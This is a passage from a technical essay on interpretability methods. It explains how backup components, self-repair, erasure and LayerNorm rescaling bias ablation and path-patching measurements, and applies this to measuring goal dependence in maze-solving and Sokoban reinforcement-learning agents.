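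In a footnote, Wang and colleagues doubted that training would select for perfectly redundant parts, but thought redundancy more likely when researchers look at only a narrow slice of what a model does. Heads that seem interchangeable on sentences about Mary and John may do different things in other text. Likewise, two encodings of a chest might be duplicates in every maze the experimenter tests, yet both be necessary in mazes with several chests or hidden ones. If so, redundancy depends on the set of mazes as well as the network, and a measured goal dependence may not carry over to new mazes.

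Mueller and colleagues note that the causality literature sometimes calls this pattern *preemption*, where a later component matters only after an earlier one has been ablated. Backups are therefore hard to find, because ablating one while the name movers are working has little effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues write that a negative interaction suppresses the backup's score, and that its effect appears only when the experimenter also ablates the heads that share its function.

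### A test for missing parts

Wang and colleagues test a proposed circuit's *faithfulness* by knocking out everything outside it and checking whether it still performs the task. Their full circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, missing it by 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers matched the model more closely, missing by 0.1. A circuit can therefore score well on this test while leaving out every backup.

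Wang and colleagues explain the problem with a toy model in which two identical circuits feed an OR gate. Either circuit is enough, so a researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful explanation that omits half of the mechanism. They therefore proposed a second criterion, *completeness*. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. The researcher removes the same set of components $K$ from both and computes

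$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit $C$ contains everything that matters, the difference between how $C$ and the full model $M$ behave should be small after any $K$ inside $C$ is removed from both. In the toy model, removing the known circuit leaves nothing in $C$, but $M$ behaves as before, so the difference is large.

We can apply the test to the maze networks from the previous section, in which the key is worth 10 with a chest and 4 without one. Suppose the experimenter has found only one encoding of the chest, proposes it as the whole circuit, and then removes it. Every encoding is then at its no-chest value, so the circuit gives the key a value of 4. In the network with two active duplicates, removing the same encoding from the full network leaves the key's value at 10, a gap of 6. In the network with a dormant backup, where the experimenter has found the primary,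 removing it from the full network leaves the key's value at 8.2, a gap of 4.2. Each gap equals the chest's effect on the key's value by routes other than the removed encoding. The test therefore detects both kinds of redundancy, but doesn't locate the missing encoding.

$K$ is hard to choose in a larger circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random sets gave small differences, and so did removing one whole class of heads at a time. But when they built sets greedily, adding heads to make the difference as large as possible, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. This showed that the circuit was still incomplete, even with its eight backup heads. One of the greedy sets combined two name movers with three heads from earlier steps of the circuit. No one had an interpretation of such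 a combination or would have thought to test it in advance.

### How path patching works

Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by asking which heads write directly to the output. Ordinary ablation can't answer this, because removing a head also changes every later head that reads from it. *Path patching* changes what one head, the sender, passes to a chosen receiver while keeping the other heads from reacting. The receiver can be an input to another head or the model's final internal state, from which it computes the logits. The procedure takes four runs:

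1. Run the model on an altered sentence, with three random names, and store each head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store each head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from the original run, and record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded value in place of the receiver's normal one. Let everything after the receiver respond, and compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

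Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. When the final state is the receiver, the comparison measures the sender's direct effect on the output, and they identified the name movers by a large drop. They then made the name movers the receivers to find the heads that influence them, and continued backwards through the model.

The procedure leaves two ways for backups to compensate. First, it freezes attention heads but not the *MLPs*, the blocks between attention layers that process each word position separately, so a backup in an MLP could still respond. Removing any single MLP after the first layer had little effect on the task, but removing all of them made the model favour the wrong name. This could mean the MLPs compensate for each other, although removing eleven of a model's twelve MLPs probably does a lot of other damage. Second, everything after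 the receiver can respond in the last run, so backups are kept out of the measurement entirely only if the receiver is the final read-out.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out in full, the network computes

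$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the four appearances as separate inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$. Patching $f_0$ in the ordinary way would also change $x_1$, mixing the effects of two paths.

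In path patching, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The researcher keeps the original input on those paths, puts a different input on all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the list is right, the output should not change. To find the share of the behaviour that the hypothesis explains, the researcher divides the average change by the change from replacing the input on every path, then subtracts the result from 1.

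Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of *induction*, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" and then reads "N" predicts "athan". In a two-layer model without MLPs, the first version of the account explained 28.2% of what the relevant heads contributed. Adding paths over three rounds raised this to 73.5%. If simple copying in such a small network uses this many paths, an agent's representation of its goal may well use more.

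### Path patching and goal dependence

The original input is a maze with a chest, and the altered input is the same maze without the chest. The sender is the encoding under test, and the receiver is the read-out of the key's value. The table compares ordinary ablation with path patching in four networks. Path patching here freezes every component except the sender. In all four networks, the key is worth 10 with the chest and 4 without it, so the true goal dependence is 60%.

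| Network | Component tested | Ordinary ablation | Path patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | Primary encoding | 18% | 60% |
| Active duplicates | Either copy | 0% | 0% |
| Counterweight | Primary encoding | 60% | 90% |
| Chain | Earlier encoding | 60% | 0% |

The results for the backup and the duplicates match those for frozen encodings in the previous section. Path patching keeps a dormant backup inactive, so the measurement shows the full loss, but an active duplicate still signals a chest. Nothing in the network with duplicates compensated for the ablation, so blocking compensation could not reveal the full loss.

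Path patching can also introduce errors. In the third network, it removes the primary encoding's 9 points but keeps the counterweight subtracting 3, so the value falls to 1. The negative name movers suggest that this problem matters in practice in language models. In the fourth network, an earlier encoding affects the key's value only through a later one. Path patching freezes the later encoding and so shows no effect, although the earlier one controls all 6 points. This is why Wang and colleagues had to work backwards one step at a time.

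Comparing path patching with ordinary ablation helps, but it doesn't show whether a network contains a dormant backup or a counterweight, because path patching gives the larger loss in both cases. That larger loss is correct for the backup but wrong for the counterweight. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to check whether the other component was already active in the original run.

The more general version of path patching can also miss duplicates. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that it measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If a network decides by a majority vote of identical components, any majority of them explains its output perfectly, and the method doesn't reveal the rest. In the maze, the hypothesis that only the first copy matters and the hypothesis that only the second copy matters each explain 100% of the chest's effect on the key.

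An experimenter who tested both hypotheses would recognise the duplicates, because two separate paths can each explain everything only if either one is enough. Replacing the input on both paths at once would then reduce the key's value to 4 and give the correct 60%. Path patching can correct for a dormant backup the experimenter has never identified, provided the procedure freezes the component containing it, but it can correct for an active duplicate only after the experimenter has found the second copy.

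## The Hydra effect and the measured size of self-repair, 2023 to 2024

Wang and colleagues found their backup name movers in one small model, on one kind of sentence. Other researchers then measured how much of an ablation's effect the rest of a model offsets, first on factual prompts and later on ordinary text. The models they used date from 2019 to 2023 and are old by 2026 standards. These studies also measured the model's choice of the next word, so any conclusion about a subgoal's value is again an inference.

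### Two measures that should have agreed

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model had 32 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, and was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the word that the intact model ranked first, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

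*The Hydra Effect* measures the importance of each layer in two ways. The first needs no ablation. Every layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which the model converts into logits after the last layer. A researcher can convert one layer's output alone and see how much it raises the score of the top word. This approximates the layer's direct effect, provided the model's final normalisation stays fixed.

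The second measure was the total effect of ablating the layer. McGrath and colleagues used resample ablation and averaged over 15 replacement prompts, because the results varied a lot between replacements.

For most prompts and layers, the loss from ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers that rely on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

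To find out why, McGrath and colleagues computed every layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top word than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the top word's score in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call *erasure*, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

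McGrath and colleagues say they have disproved the earlier suggestion that dropout causes backups. They showed only that self-repair can arise without dropout, and dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component by accident, so networks learn to tolerate failures even without dropout.

### The compensatory effect

For each ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers:

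$$CE = \sum_{l} \big[DE_{\text{ablated}}(l) - DE_{\text{intact}}(l)\big]$$

Here $DE(l)$ is the direct effect of a later attention or MLP layer $l$, and $CE$ is the *compensatory effect*. If the ablated layer contributed 2 logits and the later layers together contribute 1.4 more than before, the compensatory effect is 1.4 and the net loss is about 0.6.

They then fitted a straight line to the direct and compensatory effects across prompts, separately for each layer. At layer 23, the line explained 92% of the variance, so the compensation closely tracked how much the layer had contributed. The slope, rather than the variance explained, gives the share of the contribution that later layers restored, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an early layer caused large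 losses, but early layers have almost no direct effect, so this comparison reveals little about them.

The compensatory effect includes reduced erasure as well as restoration by backups, so 70% is a less severe bias than it would be if backups did all the restoring. The balance between the two changes with depth. Attention layers did more of the compensating after early ablations. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor of compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. Layer 23 had the most regular compensation, but it is therefore a poor example of backups taking over.

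In the earlier maze network with a dormant backup, a restored share of 70% made a goal dependence of 60% look like 18%. A counterweight can produce the same restored share without any bias. Suppose the counterweight had been subtracting 4.2 of the encoding's 6 points all along. The key was then worth 5.8 points before ablation. Ablating the encoding lowers its value to 4, the same as in a maze without a chest, so the measured goal dependence of 31% is correct.

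### Erasure and self-repair as toy models

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show how a component can have a large direct effect and no total effect. An input $u$ sets a component $x$ to the same value, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where $f$ is the response of the rest of the network. They ask which $f$ would leave $y$ unchanged when the experimenter sets $x$ to zero, and give two answers:

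- **Erasure:** $f = -x$, so the rest of the network always cancels $x$.
- **Self-repair:** $f = 0$ as long as $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise.

With $u = 6$, the output before and after the ablation is 0 under erasure and 6 under self-repair. Someone who sees only the ablation's effects can't tell the two apart, because the direct loss is 6 and the total loss is 0 in both cases.

Now let $u$ be the chest and $y$ the part of the key's value that comes from it. The ablation shows no dependence in either case. This is correct under erasure, where the key's value doesn't depend on the chest, but wrong under self-repair, where all 6 points do. Taking the chest out of the maze distinguishes the cases, because $y$ stays at 0 under erasure and drops from 6 to 0 under self-repair.

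In the self-repair model, $f$ depends on $u$ as well as on $x$. A backup can restore chest-dependent value only if information about the chest reaches it without passing through the ablated component. If the repair disappears when the chest is absent, that is evidence that the network still represents the end outside the ablated component.

The self-repair model describes only complete removal. In it, reducing $x$ from 6 to 5 would trigger the full response and raise the output to 11, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that compensation in the real model was roughly proportional to what was lost.

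### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had seen two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, and had speculated about why. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except this kind of suppression. On a large sample of web text, the reduced head kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the model's predictions.

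Copy suppression causes self-repair as a by-product, because the head has nothing to suppress if the name movers no longer predict "Mary". McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the two-name task and compared each later head's contribution before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

Roughly two-fifths of the recovery in that experiment came from heads that had been suppressing the name, and most of the rest came from heads that behave more like backups. The division isn't exact, because one negative head stopped suppressing the name and began promoting it.

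When a name mover copies a name, negative heads attend more to that name and backup heads attend less. Ablating the name mover reverses both responses, and both changes favor the correct answer.

It is less clear which part of the name mover's output the backup heads respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part that directly raises the name's score from what the later heads received, most backup heads hardly changed. Something else in the output must keep them inactive, but the researchers did not identify it. Two reasonable ways of ablating a represented end could therefore give different results. Replacing the whole component would activate the backup, while removing only the direction that a probe identifies as "chest" might leave it inactive.

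A negative head can also have a backup. If head 7 in layer 10 has already suppressed a word, the second negative head, in layer 11, suppresses it less, so ablating the first makes the second suppress more. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies of self-repair had used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on general text. They tested seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, Pythia with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. For most of them the sample was a million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They defined self-repair as

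$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A typical head matters on only a small share of tokens, so they averaged over the 2% on which each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair, usually partial. In early layers they often saw the opposite, a loss larger than the direct effect, which they call breakage.

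Breakage, or negative self-repair, doesn't necessarily mean that the network is damaged. In the maze network with a chain of encodings, ablating the earlier one causes a loss of 6 points although its direct effect is zero. The formula gives a self-repair of −6, but the network is passing the loss along the chain as it should. An agent's encoding of its end may well sit in the middle of such a chain. Rushing and Nanda call it a strong limitation that they studied only the repair of direct effects. McGrath and colleagues had left open whether networks also restore missing internal information that later components use.

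The averages also hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Two showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, a head's direct effect on a token gave no clear indication of how much ablating the head would hurt the prediction. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token more strongly after a helpful head was ablated. They write that their data exclude a simple rule such as 70% repair for all late heads.

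### Repair by rescaling

Some heads in the last layer showed self-repair even though no later attention or MLP layer existed to respond. The cause was LayerNorm, a step that divides the final internal state by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, because the head had been pushing in the same direction as other components. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains gets louder. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the change in the logit is

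$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The 2% rescaling makes this fall almost two-fifths smaller than the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for the head.

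How often the state shrinks depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the smallest Pythia model on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

Across many layers and models, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda capped the value for each token between 0% and 100%, because without the cap, the averages over all tokens ran to thousands of per cent, both positive and negative. They call the 30% a directional figure, useful for showing that the mechanism exists. Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of *self-repair*, which is a different quantity from a share of the direct effect.

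Rescaling does not necessarily bias the measurement of goal dependence. Suppose a key is worth 10 points, a single encoding carries the 6 that depend on the chest, and removing that encoding amplifies the other 4 by 5%. Resample ablation then gives a value of 4.2. Taking the chest out of the maze also gives 4.2, because no other encoding carries the chest's contribution. The true goal dependence is therefore 58%, whereas an experimenter who froze the normalisation would get 60%. An agent with no such normalisation before its read-out would not show this form of repair.

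### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the individual neurons behind the erasure that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers. They use the term *anti-erasure* for cases where a later neuron responds to a head by opposing its effect, and ablating the head removes that opposition.

A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in Llama-7B's last MLP layer, restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons involved vary from text to text. In the smallest Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

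The few strong neurons don't fully explain self-repair either. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, typically only the strongest repairing neuron had been lowering the token's logit in the intact model, so the others must have done something other than stop lowering it.

### Possible reasons for self-repair

Self-repair looks like a waste of parameters, because networks are not ablated in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the *iterative inference hypothesis*, on which many components treat the current state as a guess at the answer and refine it. On this view, several heads can do the same job. The first head to detect that the job is needed does it and signals that it is done, so later heads don't repeat it. If an experimenter removes the first head, the job is still undone when the next one runs, so that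 head does it.

Some of their evidence is fairly direct. The backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, so they are dormant on the sentences Wang and colleagues used, but not in general. They also start copying names when they receive the internal state that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that heads with very basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis would at best cover part of a model.

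They also warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of pushing a model into states that no input produces, as rescaling seems to be. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 point to several mechanisms for compensation.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write during ordinary runs of seven open model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had written. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often began to write in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the network. The same layer can therefore act as a counterweight in the intact network and as something like a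 backup after an ablation, although Patrawala and colleagues caution that a separate mechanism may produce the second response. They compared the directions of the layers' outputs, so their results don't include a restored share to compare with the 70%. The results suggest that GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backups, is a poor guide to how common counterweights are in later models.

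### Why a constant correction fails

Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that self-repair is partial. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which heads matter, and the important ones usually stand out even after repair hides much of their effect. This doesn't help a researcher measuring goal dependence, who needs to know the size of the effect.

Because the restored share varies, dividing every estimate by $1 - s$, where $s$ is the average restored share from experiments like these, is unreliable even if backups do all the restoring. Suppose the key is worth 10 in every maze. In half of the mazes, its goal dependence is 90% and a backup restores 90% of the loss. In the other half, the dependence is 30% and the backup restores 10%. The ablations give estimates of 9% and 27%, which average 18%. The average restored share is 50%, so the correction doubles the estimate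 to 36%, while the true average is 60%.

The correction fails here because repair is strongest where dependence is highest. This pattern may be realistic, since McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. To make the correction properly, an experimenter would need the restored share for the same component on the same mazes, and would have to separate the effect of backups from that of counterweights and rescaling.

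Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm, using path patching instead of ablating whole components, or avoiding zero ablation. These steps keep the network closer to its normal state, but counterweights and active duplicates can still distort the measurement.

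## Duplicated goal encodings in trained agents, 2023 to 2026

The studies of self-repair measured how language models choose the next word. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found duplicated encodings in a network that pursues a goal, an agent trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels that track the cheese and found signs that other parts of the network track it too.

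### An agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues had also trained this agent. It sees an image of the maze and earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes walks to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top-right corner.

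Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of runs. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

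The corner can be treated as a subgoal and the cheese as its end. During training, heading for the corner brought the agent close to the cheese, so it may value the corner as a means. It may also have come to favour the corner whether or not there is cheese.

### The channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around, looked at the channels, and picked out eleven whose high values followed it.

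They then used resample ablation on these eleven channels in 200 mazes. The agent's preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when they came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should be close to zero. The channels may carry a little other information, or mixing activations from two mazes may disturb the network.

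A second test covered every free square in 30 mazes. Resampling the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with the cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The cheese's location therefore affected the results for the original eleven channels and hardly affected those for the random ones, although Mini and colleagues call the result somewhat weaker than they expected.

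To turn the 40% into a share of the cheese's influence, one would also need to know how often moving the real cheese changes the preferred action in the same mazes.

### Retargeting the agent

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the agent. They took the cheese out of the maze and set a single value in one channel, number 55, to +5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. To score the edit, they used the agent's probability of taking each correct step on the shortest path to the target:

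$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$, and $n$ is the number of steps. In 13×13 mazes, the average score, which is not a success rate, was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for the edit to all eleven channels. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking to the target without a wrong or idle move, and 0.695 means 2.6%.

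Putting real cheese on the target square steered the agent better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. That is probably right, but the edits were also crude. They raised one value per channel by a hand-tuned amount, whereas real cheese produces a whole pattern of activity. Copying the full pattern of all eleven channels from a run with the cheese at the target would show how much of the shortfall comes from the crude edits.

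Such edits can also overstate what a channel normally does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unnatural activations can switch on hidden pathways and produce behaviour that misleadingly confirms the researcher's hypothesis. Using real cheese avoids this problem, which is another reason to make it the standard of comparison.

The study shows redundancy but not self-repair. The eleven channels are in the same layer, so editing one can't change the others at that step. Any repair would have to happen in later layers, and the retargeting scores don't show whether those layers compensated.

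It is also unclear how far the channels are active duplicates, any one of which would be enough. Editing one channel steered the agent almost as well as editing all eleven, and setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. Duplicates would produce both results. However, the single channel received a value of 5.5 and each of the eleven only 1.0, so the two retargeting scores are not directly comparable.

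### What survives the edit

If an experimenter sets the eleven channels to their no-cheese values and the agent still heads for the corner, the corner may be an independent goal, or its value may depend on cheese circuits that nobody has found. The edit alone is not enough to tell which.

The table gives an invented example. In both agents, heading for the corner is worth 10 points when the maze contains cheese, and the known channels supply 2 of them.

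| Agent | Supplied by undetected cheese circuits | Independent of cheese | Value after the edit | Value with no cheese in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent corner goal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hidden cheese circuits | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Taking the cheese out of the maze separates the two agents, because it affects every circuit that responds to visible cheese. It also shows how much of the cheese's influence the edit missed:

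$$\text{missed share} = \frac{Y_{\text{edit}} - Y_{\text{no cheese}}}{Y_{\text{intact}} - Y_{\text{no cheese}}}$$

The missed share is 0 for the first agent and 5/7, or 71%, for the second. The same check works for self-repair, but a positive missed share could come from either a duplicate or a backup.

The real agent still seeks the corner when there is no cheese. In mazes from which Mini and colleagues had removed the cheese, the unmodified agent was generally less likely to walk to squares far from the route to the corner. Undetected circuits that respond to visible cheese therefore can't fully explain the corner-seeking. But training may have led the agent to expect cheese at the top right, and deleting the cheese from the image would not remove that expectation, so the agent could still be going to the corner for cheese.

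Competition between the two goals can also make measured goal dependence negative. Suppose that at a decision square the agent takes the path to the corner with probability 0.3 when there is cheese down the other path, and 0.9 when there is none. The formula for goal dependence gives (0.3 − 0.9) / 0.3, or −2, because removing the cheese removes the reason to take the other path. Placing the cheese on the way to the corner would end the competition, but then every step towards the corner would also be a step towards the cheese. Keys are easier to study, because picking up a key is a separate event from opening a chest.

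### Subtracting the cheese from a whole layer

Mini and colleagues also tried an edit they could make without needing to know which channels matter. While the agent was at its starting square, they recorded all 32,768 activations in the layer with and without cheese in the maze. The difference between the two recordings is the *cheese vector*, which they subtracted from the layer's activations as the agent moved through the maze.

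At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Everything later in the network depends on this layer, so at that square the agent has to act as if the cheese were gone. The match is only approximate once the agent moves, but in 100 mazes, subtracting the vector still greatly reduced the probability that the agent would head for the cheese from the decision square.

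The researchers compared this edit with hiding the cheese from the agent, which is the input check applied to single mazes. The agent behaved the same way under both in two of their examples but differently in a third. Editing a whole layer can therefore cover circuits that nobody has identified, but it also changes everything else in the layer that varies with the cheese.

They built a similar vector for the corner from a maze altered so that its path reached further towards the top right. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. A second encoding of the corner would explain this. The vector might instead capture only the extra attraction of a path that reaches further up, in which case subtracting it would not remove the ordinary attraction.

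### Belief or motive

One objection to calling these channels a goal representation is that they may encode a belief about where the cheese is, not a motive to reach it. Moving the cheese should change an agent's beliefs but need not change what it wants. The cheese vector fits this interpretation because a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Subtracting the vector therefore seems to remove the belief that cheese is at that location rather than the motive to reach it.

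The research team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that draws the agent towards wherever the cheese is. On this view, any motive must eventually reduce to components that do something simple, such as registering a location. They added that different channels seem to start slightly different computations, each favouring the cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, the channels share information about the cheese but are not fully interchangeable. The team agreed that editing beliefs is unlikely to give reliable control over a much more capable agent.

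The objection matters less for goal dependence, because a means loses its value if its end is either unavailable or unwanted. Let $B$ be 1 if the network represents a chest as present, and $W$ be 1 if it favours opening chests. A key with 4 goal-independent points and 6 goal-dependent ones then has the value

$$Y = 4 + 6BW$$

Setting either $B$ or $W$ to zero leaves 4. Deleting the chest from the maze changes $B$, and feeding a mouse until it no longer wants the food changes $W$. An experimenter who could edit both could check one edit against the other. If removing the belief left 4 but removing the motive left 8, one of the edits was incomplete or changed something else.

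### Several targets in the same channels

The eleven channels seemed to be about cheese, but closer to the output, the agent's two goals share components. A separate analysis of the same network found a channel in the last convolutional layer that makes the agent go up. High values in this channel reliably meant that the path to the cheese led up when the cheese was in its training region, but often pointed towards the corner instead when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was at the bottom right, setting this channel to zero raised the share of mazes in which the agent found it from 40% to 52%. Ablating such a channel cannot weaken one goal without interfering with a signal that both goals use.

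A follow-up project trained a smaller network in mazes with up to three coloured keys, matching locks and a gem. In the hardest mazes, the agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to reach the gem. The project placed the three keys and the gem, one at a time, at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached.

Some channels in the first layer reliably detected a particular object, but no channel in the later layers specialised in one. The same later channels responded to all four objects, and their activity rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into separate features, did not find one feature per object either. The overall level of activity did differ between objects, and adding a constant to every activation in a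 layer was enough to change the agent's target. In a maze with one object in each of four arms, the agent normally went for the blue key 93% of the time, but with the right constant it chose the green key 94% of the time.

If a channel's level indicates the target, setting the channel to zero may make it indicate a different target rather than simply delete the end. Resampling the channel's level from a maze without the end avoids this problem.

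The four-armed maze also contained no locks, so its keys were useless. If the agent always takes the blue key first when locks make this necessary, and would take it first 25% of the time if it had no preference among the four objects, then only (100 − 93) / (100 − 25), or about 9%, of its preference for the blue key depends on the locks. The rest could be terminal value or a cached habit. But keys and locks came in pairs during training, so the network may treat a visible key as a sign of a lock somewhere. Most of the project's results also come from one training stage of one small network.

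### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Most pushes are useful only because they bring a box closer to a target, so the game has a clear structure of means and ends.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reads an agent's plan from each of its network's three layers and edits the plan in one layer at a time. In levels with a short and a long route, the edits made the agent take the long route in 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% of cases for the first, second and third layers. Edits to make it push a box the long way worked less often, in 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% of cases. The plan might therefore exist in three copies. But the layers feed into each other and run three times per move, so a change to one can spread to the rest. Adding a plan to any one layer can therefore work even if the layers don't hold separate copies.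 Only removing the plan from one layer at a time would show whether the other layers can do without that layer.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, removed parts of the plan in a similar agent. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which store where the agent and the boxes will move. They ablated a channel by setting its stored value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current image, so the channel lost its memory but could still respond to the image.

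Ablating all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Ablating a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not store paths. If the path channels had additive effects, removing 37 of 59 should lower the solve rate by about 36%. If each had one exact duplicate, removing 37 would eliminate both members of only about 39% of pairs, and the reduction would be about 22%. The observed reduction is larger than either, so there is no sign of simple duplication. However, a single wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, which would make even partly redundant channels look necessary.

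Taufeeque and colleagues also describe how activity in the path channels starts next to the targets and boxes and spreads along possible routes, while negative values spread back from obstacles along a route and cancel it. They compare these activations to a value function because the activations score each move by whether it connects a box to a target. This is close to a mechanism for giving subgoals derived value, and one could measure goal dependence by removing a target and seeing how much of the path activity disappears.

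Eight channels mainly store the locations of targets, but the network also starts new path segments next to targets directly from the image, so clearing the stored locations would probably not remove all of the targets' influence. The 10.5% loss from the non-path channels, which include these eight, therefore doesn't show that the targets matter little.

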